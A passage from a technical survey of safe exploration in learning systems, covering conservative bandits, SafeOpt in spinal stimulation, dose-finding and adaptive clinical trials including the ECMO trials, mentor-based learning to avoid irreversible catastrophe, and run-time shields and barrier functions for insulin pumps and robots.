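Garcelon and colleagues proved that the limit holds at every step with high probability, and that regret over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as without the limit. But the time spent on the baseline may also grow as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit it stays roughly constant. The proof assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes.

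A test of the algorithm used a simulated shop with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 a step and the best possible policy earned 0.603, about 7% more. Over the first 15,000 steps, the conservative algorithm never broke the limit, while the ordinary version often did, especially when the limit was tight. The conservative version took longer to learn, and longer still with a smaller $\alpha$. The results support the proof, but few real systems could wait for the benefits, since each step stood for a month and the full run of 70,000 steps would have lasted more than 5,800 years.

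Their algorithm needs a model of the environment. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, need no model because they use importance sampling to check the limit against the system's own data. However, unstable weights are again a problem in long records.

### Moving outward from a safe setting

A budget for losses permits one terrible result if the system's earlier gains are large enough to offset it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which instead requires every trial to stay above a safety threshold. SafeOpt applies only to bandit problems. It needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe and an assumption about how fast results can change between similar settings.

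For example, a therapist is adjusting an electrical stimulator for a patient who rates her comfort from 0 to 10. No setting may score below 4. The therapist knows that a current of 2 milliamps is safe and assumes that comfort never changes by more than 2 points per milliamp. SafeOpt repeats four steps:

1. Estimate a range of plausible scores for every setting. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to give similar results and uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tried. Suppose the range at 2 milliamps is 7 to 8.
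2. Work out which settings are safe. In the worst case, comfort is 7 at 2 milliamps and falls by 2 points per milliamp, so every current up to 3.5 milliamps keeps it at 4 or above.
3. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best and those that might prove other settings safe.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest range.

If the patient tries 3 milliamps and the new range there starts at 6.5, the safe set grows to 4.25 milliamps. In general, SafeOpt accepts a new setting $x'$ if some setting $x$ in the safe set satisfies

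$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the bottom of the range at $x$, $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the settings, $h$ is the threshold, and $L$ is now the fastest rate at which results can change. If the assumptions hold, every trial in the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Step 3 makes SafeOpt use some trials near the edge of the safe set, even when those settings look mediocre, because testing them can show that better settings are safe. Sui and colleagues found that an algorithm that always took the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck because it skipped these tests. SafeOpt can also get stuck, since it never reaches the best electrode pattern if that pattern lies beyond a group of painful ones. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, an algorithm with no safety limit found better settings than SafeOpt could reach, but it tried unsafe settings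 along the way.

Suppose the smoothness assumption is wrong. Comfort is 6.5 at 3 milliamps, but just above that the current reaches another nerve, and comfort falls by 8 points per milliamp. At 3.5 milliamps it is 2.5. SafeOpt has already marked that setting as safe, and it has no data to the contrary until the patient feels the pain. A therapist could guard against this by assuming from the start that comfort could fall by 8 points per milliamp. The first step from 2 milliamps could then be at most 0.375 milliamps, and the patient would sit through many more trials.

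Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, acknowledge that $L$ may be hard to estimate in practice. A system can instead drop $L$ and accept any setting whose whole range lies above the threshold, but the Gaussian process still relies on an assumption about how quickly results vary. Somebody must also decide how wide to make the ranges. At the hundredth trial, with $\delta$ at 5% and every other constant set to 1, the formula in the 2015 proof gives a margin of 363 standard deviations on each side, so hardly any new setting would pass. The 2018 formula gives about 4. Both formulas include a limit on how irregular the true response can be, which nobody can measure in a patient beforehand.

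The comparison method in the 2018 paper could control the risk of only one trial at a time. To keep the total risk over 100 trials at 10%, the researchers had to allow only a 0.1% risk per trial, and this limit was so strict that the method never found the best setting.

### Evidence from nerve stimulation

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt partly for people with spinal cord injuries, who can regain some movement when implanted electrodes stimulate the spinal cord. In their 2015 paper, they ran SafeOpt on measurements from 351 spinal stimulations in rats, and it rarely chose a setting whose result fell below the safety threshold.

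The 2018 paper reports a test of StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient. StageOpt is a version of SafeOpt that expands the safe set first and then looks for the best setting. The patient tried to grip during 564 trials over ten weeks while the algorithm chose among patterns for 32 electrode channels. It never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns clearly did better than the physician's best choice.

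If the trials were independent, 564 of them without an unsafe choice are compatible, by the $3/n$ rule, with a true rate of unsafe choices of up to about 0.5% for this patient. They provide little evidence about other patients. The comparison with the physician is also weaker than it looks. StageOpt assumes that the patient's responses stay the same, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, but ten weeks of gripping might have improved them. The later patterns may have done better partly because the patient had recovered some strength.

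*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes another spinal experiment, which aimed to activate chosen muscles without activating others. Therapists began with 132 ordinary stimulations to give the algorithm data. The algorithm then chose 441 of the next 504, and the therapists ran the other 63. They supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements that fitted clinical experience. These precautions were sensible for treating a patient, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the safety came from the algorithm. Sarikhani, Ferleger and Mitchell (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, applied the approach to patients with Parkinson's disease and essential tremor.

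Psychiatric uses may be harder. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated treatment effects of the sizes typical in neurology and psychiatry, most of which are small. Standard Bayesian optimisation (SafeOpt is a variant) did poorly when effects were small, because the model was most uncertain at the edges of the range of settings and the algorithm kept sampling there. In a patient, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. Corrections that reduced sampling at the edges improved the results substantially, but only in simulation.

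### Choosing the next patient's dose

Cancer doctors face a similar problem when they first give a new drug to people. They want the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and commonly aim for one at which about a quarter of patients have severe side effects. Traditionally, they treat patients in groups of three and raise the dose if nobody in the group has a severe reaction, a rule that uses little of the data from earlier patients.

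*Continual Reassessment Method* (O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher, 1990) proposed a rule that uses all the results. Doctors start with a model of how toxicity rises with dose and update it after each patient. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed escalation with overdose control, in which the next patient gets the highest dose whose toxicity has at most a set chance, often 25%, of exceeding the target.

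An invented case shows how the rules can give different results. The doctors think a drug is equally likely to be harsh, middling or mild. The table gives the share of patients who would have severe side effects.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh drug | 10% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Middling drug | 5% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| Mild drug | 2% | 5% | 12% | 25% |

The first patient takes dose 2 and is fine. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drug is harsh falls from 33% to 29%, and the estimated toxicity is 13% at dose 2, 26% at dose 3 and 43% at dose 4. Continual reassessment gives the next patient dose 3, whose estimated toxicity is closest to the 25% target. Overdose control stays at dose 2, because dose 3 exceeds the target if the drug is harsh, and a 29% chance of that is too high. It gives the next two patients dose 2. If they are also fine, the chance that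 the drug is harsh falls to 22% and the fourth patient gets dose 3.

Suppose instead that the second patient takes dose 3 and has a severe reaction. The estimates rise to 17% at dose 2 and 33% at dose 3. Continual reassessment goes back to dose 2, but only by a narrow margin, because it treats a dose 8 points above the target as no worse than one 8 points below. Many doctors would consider the higher dose worse. Later versions of the method commonly start at the lowest dose and never skip an untried one. Overdose control protects against high doses more directly, but it leaves more patients on low ones, and a dose too weak to work also harms someone with advanced cancer.

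Like SafeOpt, dose-finding depends on an assumption of its own, that a higher dose is never less toxic. But SafeOpt is designed to avoid every unsafe trial, while in dose-finding a quarter of patients at the chosen dose are expected to have a severe reaction. People with few other options may agree to that risk, but someone whose insulin calculator already works well has much less reason to.

### Should the odds follow the results?

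Once doctors have settled on a dose, they usually compare the new treatment with the existing one by assigning patients at random. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that disagreement within the expert community is enough, even if individual doctors feel sure which treatment is better.

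Adaptive allocation changes the odds of getting each treatment during a trial so that more patients get whichever is ahead, much as a bandit algorithm does. Supporters say that a patient who joins halfway through should benefit from what earlier patients went through. Critics reply that results strong enough to justify changing the odds may also be strong enough to justify stopping the trial, and that weaker results give no reason to change the odds. Supporters answer that evidence comes in degrees, so the odds can change by degrees too. That is a good answer if the early results are reliable, but they often aren't. For example, if one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, and ten patients have had each, the worse treatment has a 25% chance of being ahead.

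Uneven groups also give less information per patient. A trial that splits patients 90 to 10 needs about 278 patients to compare two treatments as precisely as a trial with 50 in each group. Only 28 patients get the treatment that seems worse, instead of 50, but the trial takes nearly three times as long, and patients outside it wait longer for the answer. Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, raise objections of this kind to adaptive trials of two treatments.

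The risk also depends on when a patient joins. Early patients have even odds of getting the better treatment and later ones have better odds, so anyone who can safely wait has a reason to let others go first. Informed consent would require explaining this. Someone with an acute illness can't wait, and may be too ill to read a consent form. With software that learns from thousands of small decisions, people usually consent once, long before the software chooses most of its experiments. They can leave if the experiments are a nuisance, and Gazi and colleagues include disengagement, harm and burden among the limits on exploration with people.

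### One infant in the comparison group

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan were using extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to treat newborns whose lungs were failing. They believed ECMO saved lives and were reluctant to give half the infants in a trial conventional care. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) therefore used an adaptive lottery in their trial, *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*.

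The lottery worked like drawing a ball from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. When an infant survived, the doctors added a ball for the treatment that infant had received, and when one died, they added a ball for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one in favour of ECMO. The second received conventional care and died, which raised the odds to three to one. The remaining ten infants all received ECMO and survived.

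The trial showed almost nothing about conventional care because only one infant received it. At 95% confidence, that infant's death is compatible with any survival rate up to 95%, and the eleven survivals out of eleven in the other group are compatible with any rate above 76%. The two treatments could have been equally good on these figures alone. The significance of the result also depended on the method of analysis, which statisticians argued over for years. If treatment had made no difference and one infant was bound to die, the lottery had about a 4% chance of assigning the infants exactly as it did. An ordinary test that ignores the lottery gives one in twelve, or 8%.

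Suppose the doctors had put six infants in each group, and everyone on ECMO had lived while everyone else had died. If treatment made no difference, the chance of such a split would be 1 in 924. Few people would have disputed the result, but five more infants would have died than in the actual trial.

The Michigan trial did not convince other doctors, so more infants entered trials. In Boston, O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues (1989) assigned infants to ECMO or conventional care with even odds until four had died in one group, and then gave every later infant ECMO. Before the switch, four of the ten infants on conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The doctors asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, which drew strong criticism. A larger British trial, published in 1996, used even odds throughout. Thirty of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO died,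 compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care, and this convinced most doctors that ECMO was better. If the infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 more of them would have lived.

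## What can be done when a mistake cannot be undone?

A system can return to the baseline and make up the loss after a slightly wrong dose, but not after a patient has died or lost a kidney. Researchers who study irreversible mistakes have mostly proposed that the system ask an expert, called a mentor, before acting in an unfamiliar situation. They have proved that such a system can learn safely while asking less and less often, but the proofs depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a hospital ward.

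### Why low regret is not enough

An algorithm can bring its average regret towards zero by trying everything, provided that no single mistake does too much harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes this. In some models, actions have no lasting effect; in others, the system restarts after each episode or can always get back to where it was. Without this assumption, an untried action might lead to a permanent disaster, and the system can find out only by trying it.

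Small risks also add up over many decisions, like the risk of a long period of low blood sugar over a year of meals. If each decision has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 decisions is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per decision would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Steadily reducing the risk of catastrophe per decision may not be enough to prevent one. Suppose the risk is 1% at the first decision and then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of the decision. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 14% over 10,000 decisions and about two in a billion over a million decisions, because the total risk keeps growing while the average risk per decision falls.

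### Learning from a mentor's answers

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore score a system by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the case at decision $t$, $y_t$ is the action, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\mu_t$ is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe if none has happened before. At any decision, the system can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. Regret now means the mentor's product minus the system's. The system never observes $\mu_t$, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

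To apply an answer to a new case, the system relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The mentor's policy is $\pi^m$. If the system treats case $x$ as the mentor would treat case $x'$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases.

The first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose share of requests for help shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, there are problems in which the algorithm is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

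The proof constructs such a problem. For example, let $L$ be 1, and let the system make a million decisions and ask 1,000 questions. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, carries no risk. The other carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges, so the safe action can switch at an edge without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The system asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong decisions at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

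This mentor's policy has thousands of unrelated exceptions. The second theorem covers mentors whose policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known family simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. One such family is "raise the dose when blood pressure is below a cutoff", with the cutoff unknown. For this family, the theorem also requires that the cases don't cluster too tightly around a few values. The algorithm has two parts:

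- It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. It then draws its proposed action from the weighted policies, which limits the number of mistakes.
- It takes the proposed action only if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar earlier case, and asks otherwise. By local generalisation, this limits the risk from each mistake.

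If we set constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, the theorem's formulas give about 100 mistakes for a million decisions with one measurement per case. Each mistake adds at most 0.01% to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. The system asks roughly 100,000 times, or at one decision in ten.

With ten measurements per case, the same formulas give about 720,000 requests and an added risk of 52%. Cases described by many measurements are rarely close to one another, so the system has to ask much more often. These figures come from upper limits, so a real system might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

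Both regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows. Designers set a stricter test of similarity at the start if they expect the system to run for longer, so this result doesn't mean that the accumulated risk falls during use.

### States that cannot be left

In the 2024 model, only catastrophes count, and the system and the mentor are judged on the same series of cases. In medicine, a treatment also has to help, and one bad decision can change every case that follows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some states can't be left and nobody resets the system.

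Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system cannot tell which is which. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the system only with the best it could do from its present state. By that standard, a system in Hell has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the system separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the system reaches Hell, the system's regret is $T-1$, almost the maximum.

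They prove that total regret and the number of requests can both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per decision and the share of requests approach zero. The main step of the proof builds on the earlier theorem. A wrong action can do lasting damage by changing the probabilities of the next state. At worst, the system loses all later reward, which is at most one unit per step. If $R$ is the limit on the total added risk, regret is at most $(T+1)R$. For example, if $R$ is 1% over a million decisions, the system loses at most about 10,000 units of a possible million. $R$ shrinks as $T$ grows, so the loss per decision shrinks too.

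The theorem still assumes that the mentor's policy is learnable and never changes, that the system observes the whole state and measures similarity perfectly, and that following the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the system will come close to the mentor's performance. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires too much computation.

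### Assuming the worst

A system can also recognise danger without measuring distances between cases. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a system that keeps many models of the world and updates the probability of each from data. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold $\beta$, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. If every policy would earn nothing in at least one of them, the system defers to its mentor. It also sometimes defers when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than its own cautious policy would, which lets it learn from the mentor's actions.

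Suppose nobody on a ward has ever received two particular drugs together. Another model fits the data so far as well as the true model does, but predicts that reward will be zero forever once someone gives both drugs. As long as the system still considers that model, giving both drugs has a worst-case value of zero, so the system chooses something else or asks, even though nobody listed the combination as dangerous. Cohen and Hutter prove that a high enough $\beta$ makes the system very unlikely to be the first to cause any given new event, provided the event is simple enough for the models to detect.

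The required $\beta$ can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the true model's starting probability and $c_E$ is the twin's probability divided by the true model's. If $w$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a $\beta$ of 95% guarantees nothing, and keeping the chance of failure below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which in practice could raise $w$. It wouldn't raise $c_E$, because no data can separate the twins until the event happens.

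Unlike Plaut and colleagues' algorithms, this system learns from rewards and can outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the system learns to favour the one that earns twice as much. However, the true model must be among those the system considers, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter prove only that the system eventually matches the mentor, and they do not say how long that takes.

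*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler design with a proven rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the system's models allow for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number the designer picks. After a long run of good rewards, the system has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It defers when its expected value falls to −1, which must happen if it assigns a probability of at least $2/(L+1)$ to permanent disaster, or 0.2% when $L$ is 999.

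The system also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, so that it learns to do at least about as well as the best mentor. These handovers become rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the published schedule would still have mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the ideal version can't be computed and that it also avoids harmless novelties, including improvements beyond any mentor's ability.

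### The assumptions on a hospital ward

In a hypothetical ward, software sets the vasopressor dose for 20 patients every hour. It makes 480 decisions a day and would take nearly six years to reach a million. If it refers one decision in ten to a doctor, the doctor gets 48 requests a day. At the rate calculated for ten measurements, the doctor gets about 345, or one every four minutes, day and night. Requests would be most frequent at the beginning, when almost every case is new.

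The proofs assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. But on the ward, the doctor may be resuscitating someone else, and leaving a dose unchanged while blood pressure collapses is itself a decision. If 2% of the 48 daily requests are not answered in time, and each of those carries a 0.1% chance of irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 30%. The theorems do not account for this risk. Software that blocks dangerous doses would respond faster, but somebody would have to define those doses in advance.

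The mentor must also be competent, because the guarantees only compare the system with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that risky applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that has none. This rule is sensible, but it is very strict when performance is measured by multiplying together the chances of avoiding harm in each of a million decisions. If a good doctor causes irreversible harm once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of a million decisions without harm is practically zero. The system's regret, which is measured against the doctor's chance, is then close to zero or negative however badly the system performs. The paper also proves the same limit for the sum of the risks, which suits a hospital ward better because the other patients still need treatment after one has been harmed.

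Doctors also change shifts and disagree. Plaut and colleagues' proofs require all answers to come from a single fixed policy, which is impossible if two doctors answer the same case differently. Ebtekar and Cohen's design allows for several mentors, but neither approach allows for a doctor who answers less carefully after many interruptions.

The remaining assumption is that similar cases call for similar actions. But fluid that helps one patient could flood the lungs of another who has identical readings and unrecorded heart failure. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would treat them as very different. They also say the system doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar, only a way to detect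 unfamiliar ones. This is a fair answer when the records contain the important difference, but no measure of similarity can use a diagnosis that isn't there. They also acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly is an unsolved problem.

If no mentor is available, a system can sometimes decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while following the policy gives at most 1 and can lead to unlimited losses. They prove that an algorithm that always acts on the first case, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret if extreme cases are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low average regret if every case is far from familiar ones.

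One algorithm abstains on cases too different from familiar ones. On the rest, it acts until results show that a group of similar cases does badly. Its average regret approaches zero if new cases keep coming from the same distribution and similar cases give similar results. In medicine, some patients would still be harmed before the algorithm learned to abstain on cases like theirs. The algorithm also needs an option that is always safe. An insulin calculator can fall back on the standard formula, which comes fairly close to that, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may have no safe option at all.

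## Can an unsafe action be blocked before it is carried out?

A shield is a software component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, while the policy that proposes them keeps learning. It can check an action in a fraction of a second, whereas a doctor may take minutes to answer a request for help. Building a shield is harder than listing forbidden actions, because an action can make harm unavoidable long before any reading looks dangerous.

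### Working backwards from the hazard

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Software controls the valve and tries to learn to save energy.

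A rule that closes the valve at 99 litres would fail. If the valve opens at 97 litres, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in. The shield therefore has to stop the valve from opening above 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits automatically:

1. Describe the hazards, and make a rough model of every state that each action could lead to.
2. Mark the hazardous states as unsafe.
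3. Mark any other state as unsafe if every action available there could lead to a marked state.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds no new marks. From the remaining states, the software can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do within the model.
5. During use, allow an action only if every state it could lead to is unmarked.

For the tank, this meant working through 602 states, which took less than a second. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

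The model can be crude. For example, the tank's shield doesn't model energy use, which is left to the learning software. But the model has to include everything that could really happen. If an observation contradicts the model, the shield built by Alshiekh and colleagues permits every action from then on, because its proof no longer applies. A medical device would need to raise an alarm instead.

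### Insulin that is already in the body

Some insulin pumps stop delivery when they predict low blood sugar. They have to predict it because stopping the pump doesn't remove the insulin already given. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use a simple model of this delay. With no food arriving and insulin in the blood back at its usual level, it reduces to

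$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -GX, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = -p_2X$$

where $G$ is glucose, $X$ is the strength of insulin's remaining effect, and $p_2$ is the rate at which that effect fades. If glucose is $G_0$ and falling by $v$ mg/dL a minute when these conditions begin, it eventually levels off at

$$G_{\min} = G_0\,e^{-v/(p_2G_0)}$$

In Tian and colleagues' estimated patient model, $p_2$ is 0.0142 per minute, so insulin's effect halves every 49 minutes. If the pump stops when glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, glucose still falls below 70 nearly an hour and a half later and levels off at 58. The pump would have to stop at about 124 to keep glucose above 70. The calculation leaves out the body's own defences against low glucose, so a real fall might be smaller.

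### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function gives a smoother filter than simply stopping the pump. It is a number $h(x)$ that is zero or more in the states from which the system can stay safe. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $f$ describes how the state $x$ changes without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. The first term is therefore the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and grows as $h$ grows, so $h$ may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

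For an insulin pump, let $h$ be the lowest glucose predicted if delivery stopped now, minus 70. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers that prediction by 40 mg/dL, and let $\alpha(h)$ be $0.02h$ per minute. If the pump delivers $u$ units a minute, the inequality becomes

$$-40u + 0.02h \ge 0$$

When the predicted lowest glucose is 100, $h$ is 30 and the pump may deliver up to 0.015 units a minute, or 0.9 units an hour. If the learned policy outputs 1.5 units an hour, the filter reduces it to 0.9. When the prediction is 80, the limit is 0.3 units an hour, and at 70 it is zero.

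This barrier function was easy to find because the pump can always stop. A drone can't stop as easily in mid-air, and finding a valid barrier function for a machine with many moving parts and limited power can take too much computation to be practical.

### A proof for simulated robots

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid most of that computation by using a backup policy, which serves the same purpose as stopping the pump. They prove safety directly only for a small set of states in which a simple controller can hold the robot indefinitely. At each decision, the software simulates the backup policy from the present state. If the simulated robot returns to the small set in time without breaking a limit, the present state is safe. Of the actions that satisfy barrier conditions calculated from this simulation, the filter then selects the one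 closest to the learned policy's choice.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy to return as quickly as possible. Nobody has to prove that the policy works everywhere, because a poor one only shrinks the set of states the filter accepts.

Software that blocks unsafe actions can provably keep a robot within its limits forever, whatever the learned policy proposes, if the robot starts within a certain set of states. The proof assumes that the software knows exactly how the robot moves, that nothing random affects the robot, and that the software makes decisions often enough. The action must also enter the equations of motion linearly.

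In one test, a simulated drone tried to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres under a 3-metre ceiling. With the new method, it never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 flights. CPO, the constrained method described earlier, kept the drone below the ceiling in 70% of flights. An older method with a barrier function also kept it below every time, but its typical position error was 3.71 metres, compared with 0.59 metres for the new method. With a backup policy designed by hand instead of learned, the error was 1.34 metres. The new method was also safe in every run of a simpler lane-keeping task.

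By the $3/n$ rule, 10,000 flights without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.03%. But the filter used the simulator's own equations, so the flights mainly confirm that the proof and the code are correct. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, real hardware and limits based on perception to future work. All three matter for a patient, whose response to insulin nobody knows exactly.

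### Blending instead of blocking

Tian and colleagues mix the learned action with one from a safe controller:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

The safe controller uses a patient model to plan several doses that keep glucose within limits, gives the first one, and then plans again. The weight on the controller's dose, $\beta$, starts close to 1 in every state. If the controller recommends 2 units and the learned policy recommends 6, the patient gets 2.4 units when $\beta$ is 0.9 and 5.2 units when it is 0.2.

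With experience, the software moves the weight $\beta$ towards whichever mixture it expects to earn the highest return. States that occur often contribute more to these updates, so the learned policy tends to gain influence there first. This protects patients less reliably than a shield does, because $\beta$ can fall if the software overestimates the value of a dangerously large dose. If $\beta$ reaches zero, the safe controller has no influence.

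The diabetes experiment was a simulation. The safe controller used a model based on measurements of real patients, but insulin's effect faded only about a third as fast in the simulated patient as in that model. With the safe controller, none of the first 100 episodes in any of five runs ended in failure (crossing a preset safety limit). An ordinary learning algorithm averaged 19 failures per 100 episodes, and CPO averaged 8. In a more complex simulation, where the software could also inject glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, the averages were 0 with the safe controller, 59 for the ordinary algorithm and 72 for CPO.

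The safe controller on its own had no failures in either simulation, so although learning improved glucose control, the experiment doesn't show that it improved safety. The limits that defined failure may also have been very wide. The reward function has its largest penalty for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, and if the same limits defined failure, an episode could include a coma and still count as safe.

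### When the model or the sensor is wrong

The parameters in this experiment show how much a model error can matter. In the simulated patient, $p_2$ is 0.005, so insulin's effect takes 139 minutes to halve. When glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the formula above gives a threshold of about 195 mg/dL for stopping the pump, but the safe controller's model gives 124. If the pump stopped at 124, this patient's glucose would still fall below 70 about an hour and a half later.

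Tian and colleagues also varied the simulated patient to look for failures. The system failed only when insulin both left the blood and lost its effect at three-eighths of the modelled speed or less. The safe controller's misleading forecasts caused all the failures, which stopped once the learned policy had enough experience to correct the controller. This is the best argument for blending, since a fixed shield built on the same model would keep making the same mistake. Some shields update their models as conditions change, but those updates can also be wrong.

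A filter with a perfect model can still fail if its sensor is faulty. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, but the sensor reads 125. The filter predicts that glucose will fall no lower than 71, so it lets the insulin pump keep running. In fact, glucose would drop to 58 even if the pump stopped immediately.

Designers can add a margin for such errors, but the filter will then block more doses. At 40 mg/dL per unit, the 7-unit breakfast dose from earlier lowers glucose by 280 mg/dL, so a filter that ignored the meal's carbohydrate would block almost every mealtime dose. A filter that counts the carbohydrate relies on the patient finishing breakfast. A shield that had to allow for a long run after every meal might also block most doses, leaving glucose high for years.

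One compromise is to accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that calculates how low the software can keep the probability of ever reaching a hazard, and lets designers set a risk threshold for the shield. Its examples are small simulated grids containing lava or a pursuer. The tool can generate the whole model of such a grid automatically, but nobody can generate a model of a patient that way.

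Sometimes no safe action is left. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a safe action is always available under their shield, provided that the system starts in a safe state and the model is correct. But a patient may inject extra insulin by hand or go for a run, and the pump can then only stop delivering insulin. Without glucagon, it cannot raise glucose. It needs a fallback, such as an alarm telling the patient to eat sugar, though this fails if the patient sleeps through it.

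### Why the filter has to stay on

When a shield replaces an action, the learning software still has to score the rejected action. Suppose the policy selects 14 units, the shield reduces the dose to 7, and the patient does well. If the software credits that result to the 14-unit dose, the score does not train the policy to avoid that dose. The designer can penalise rejected actions instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that, with either scoring rule, the shield must stay on after training.

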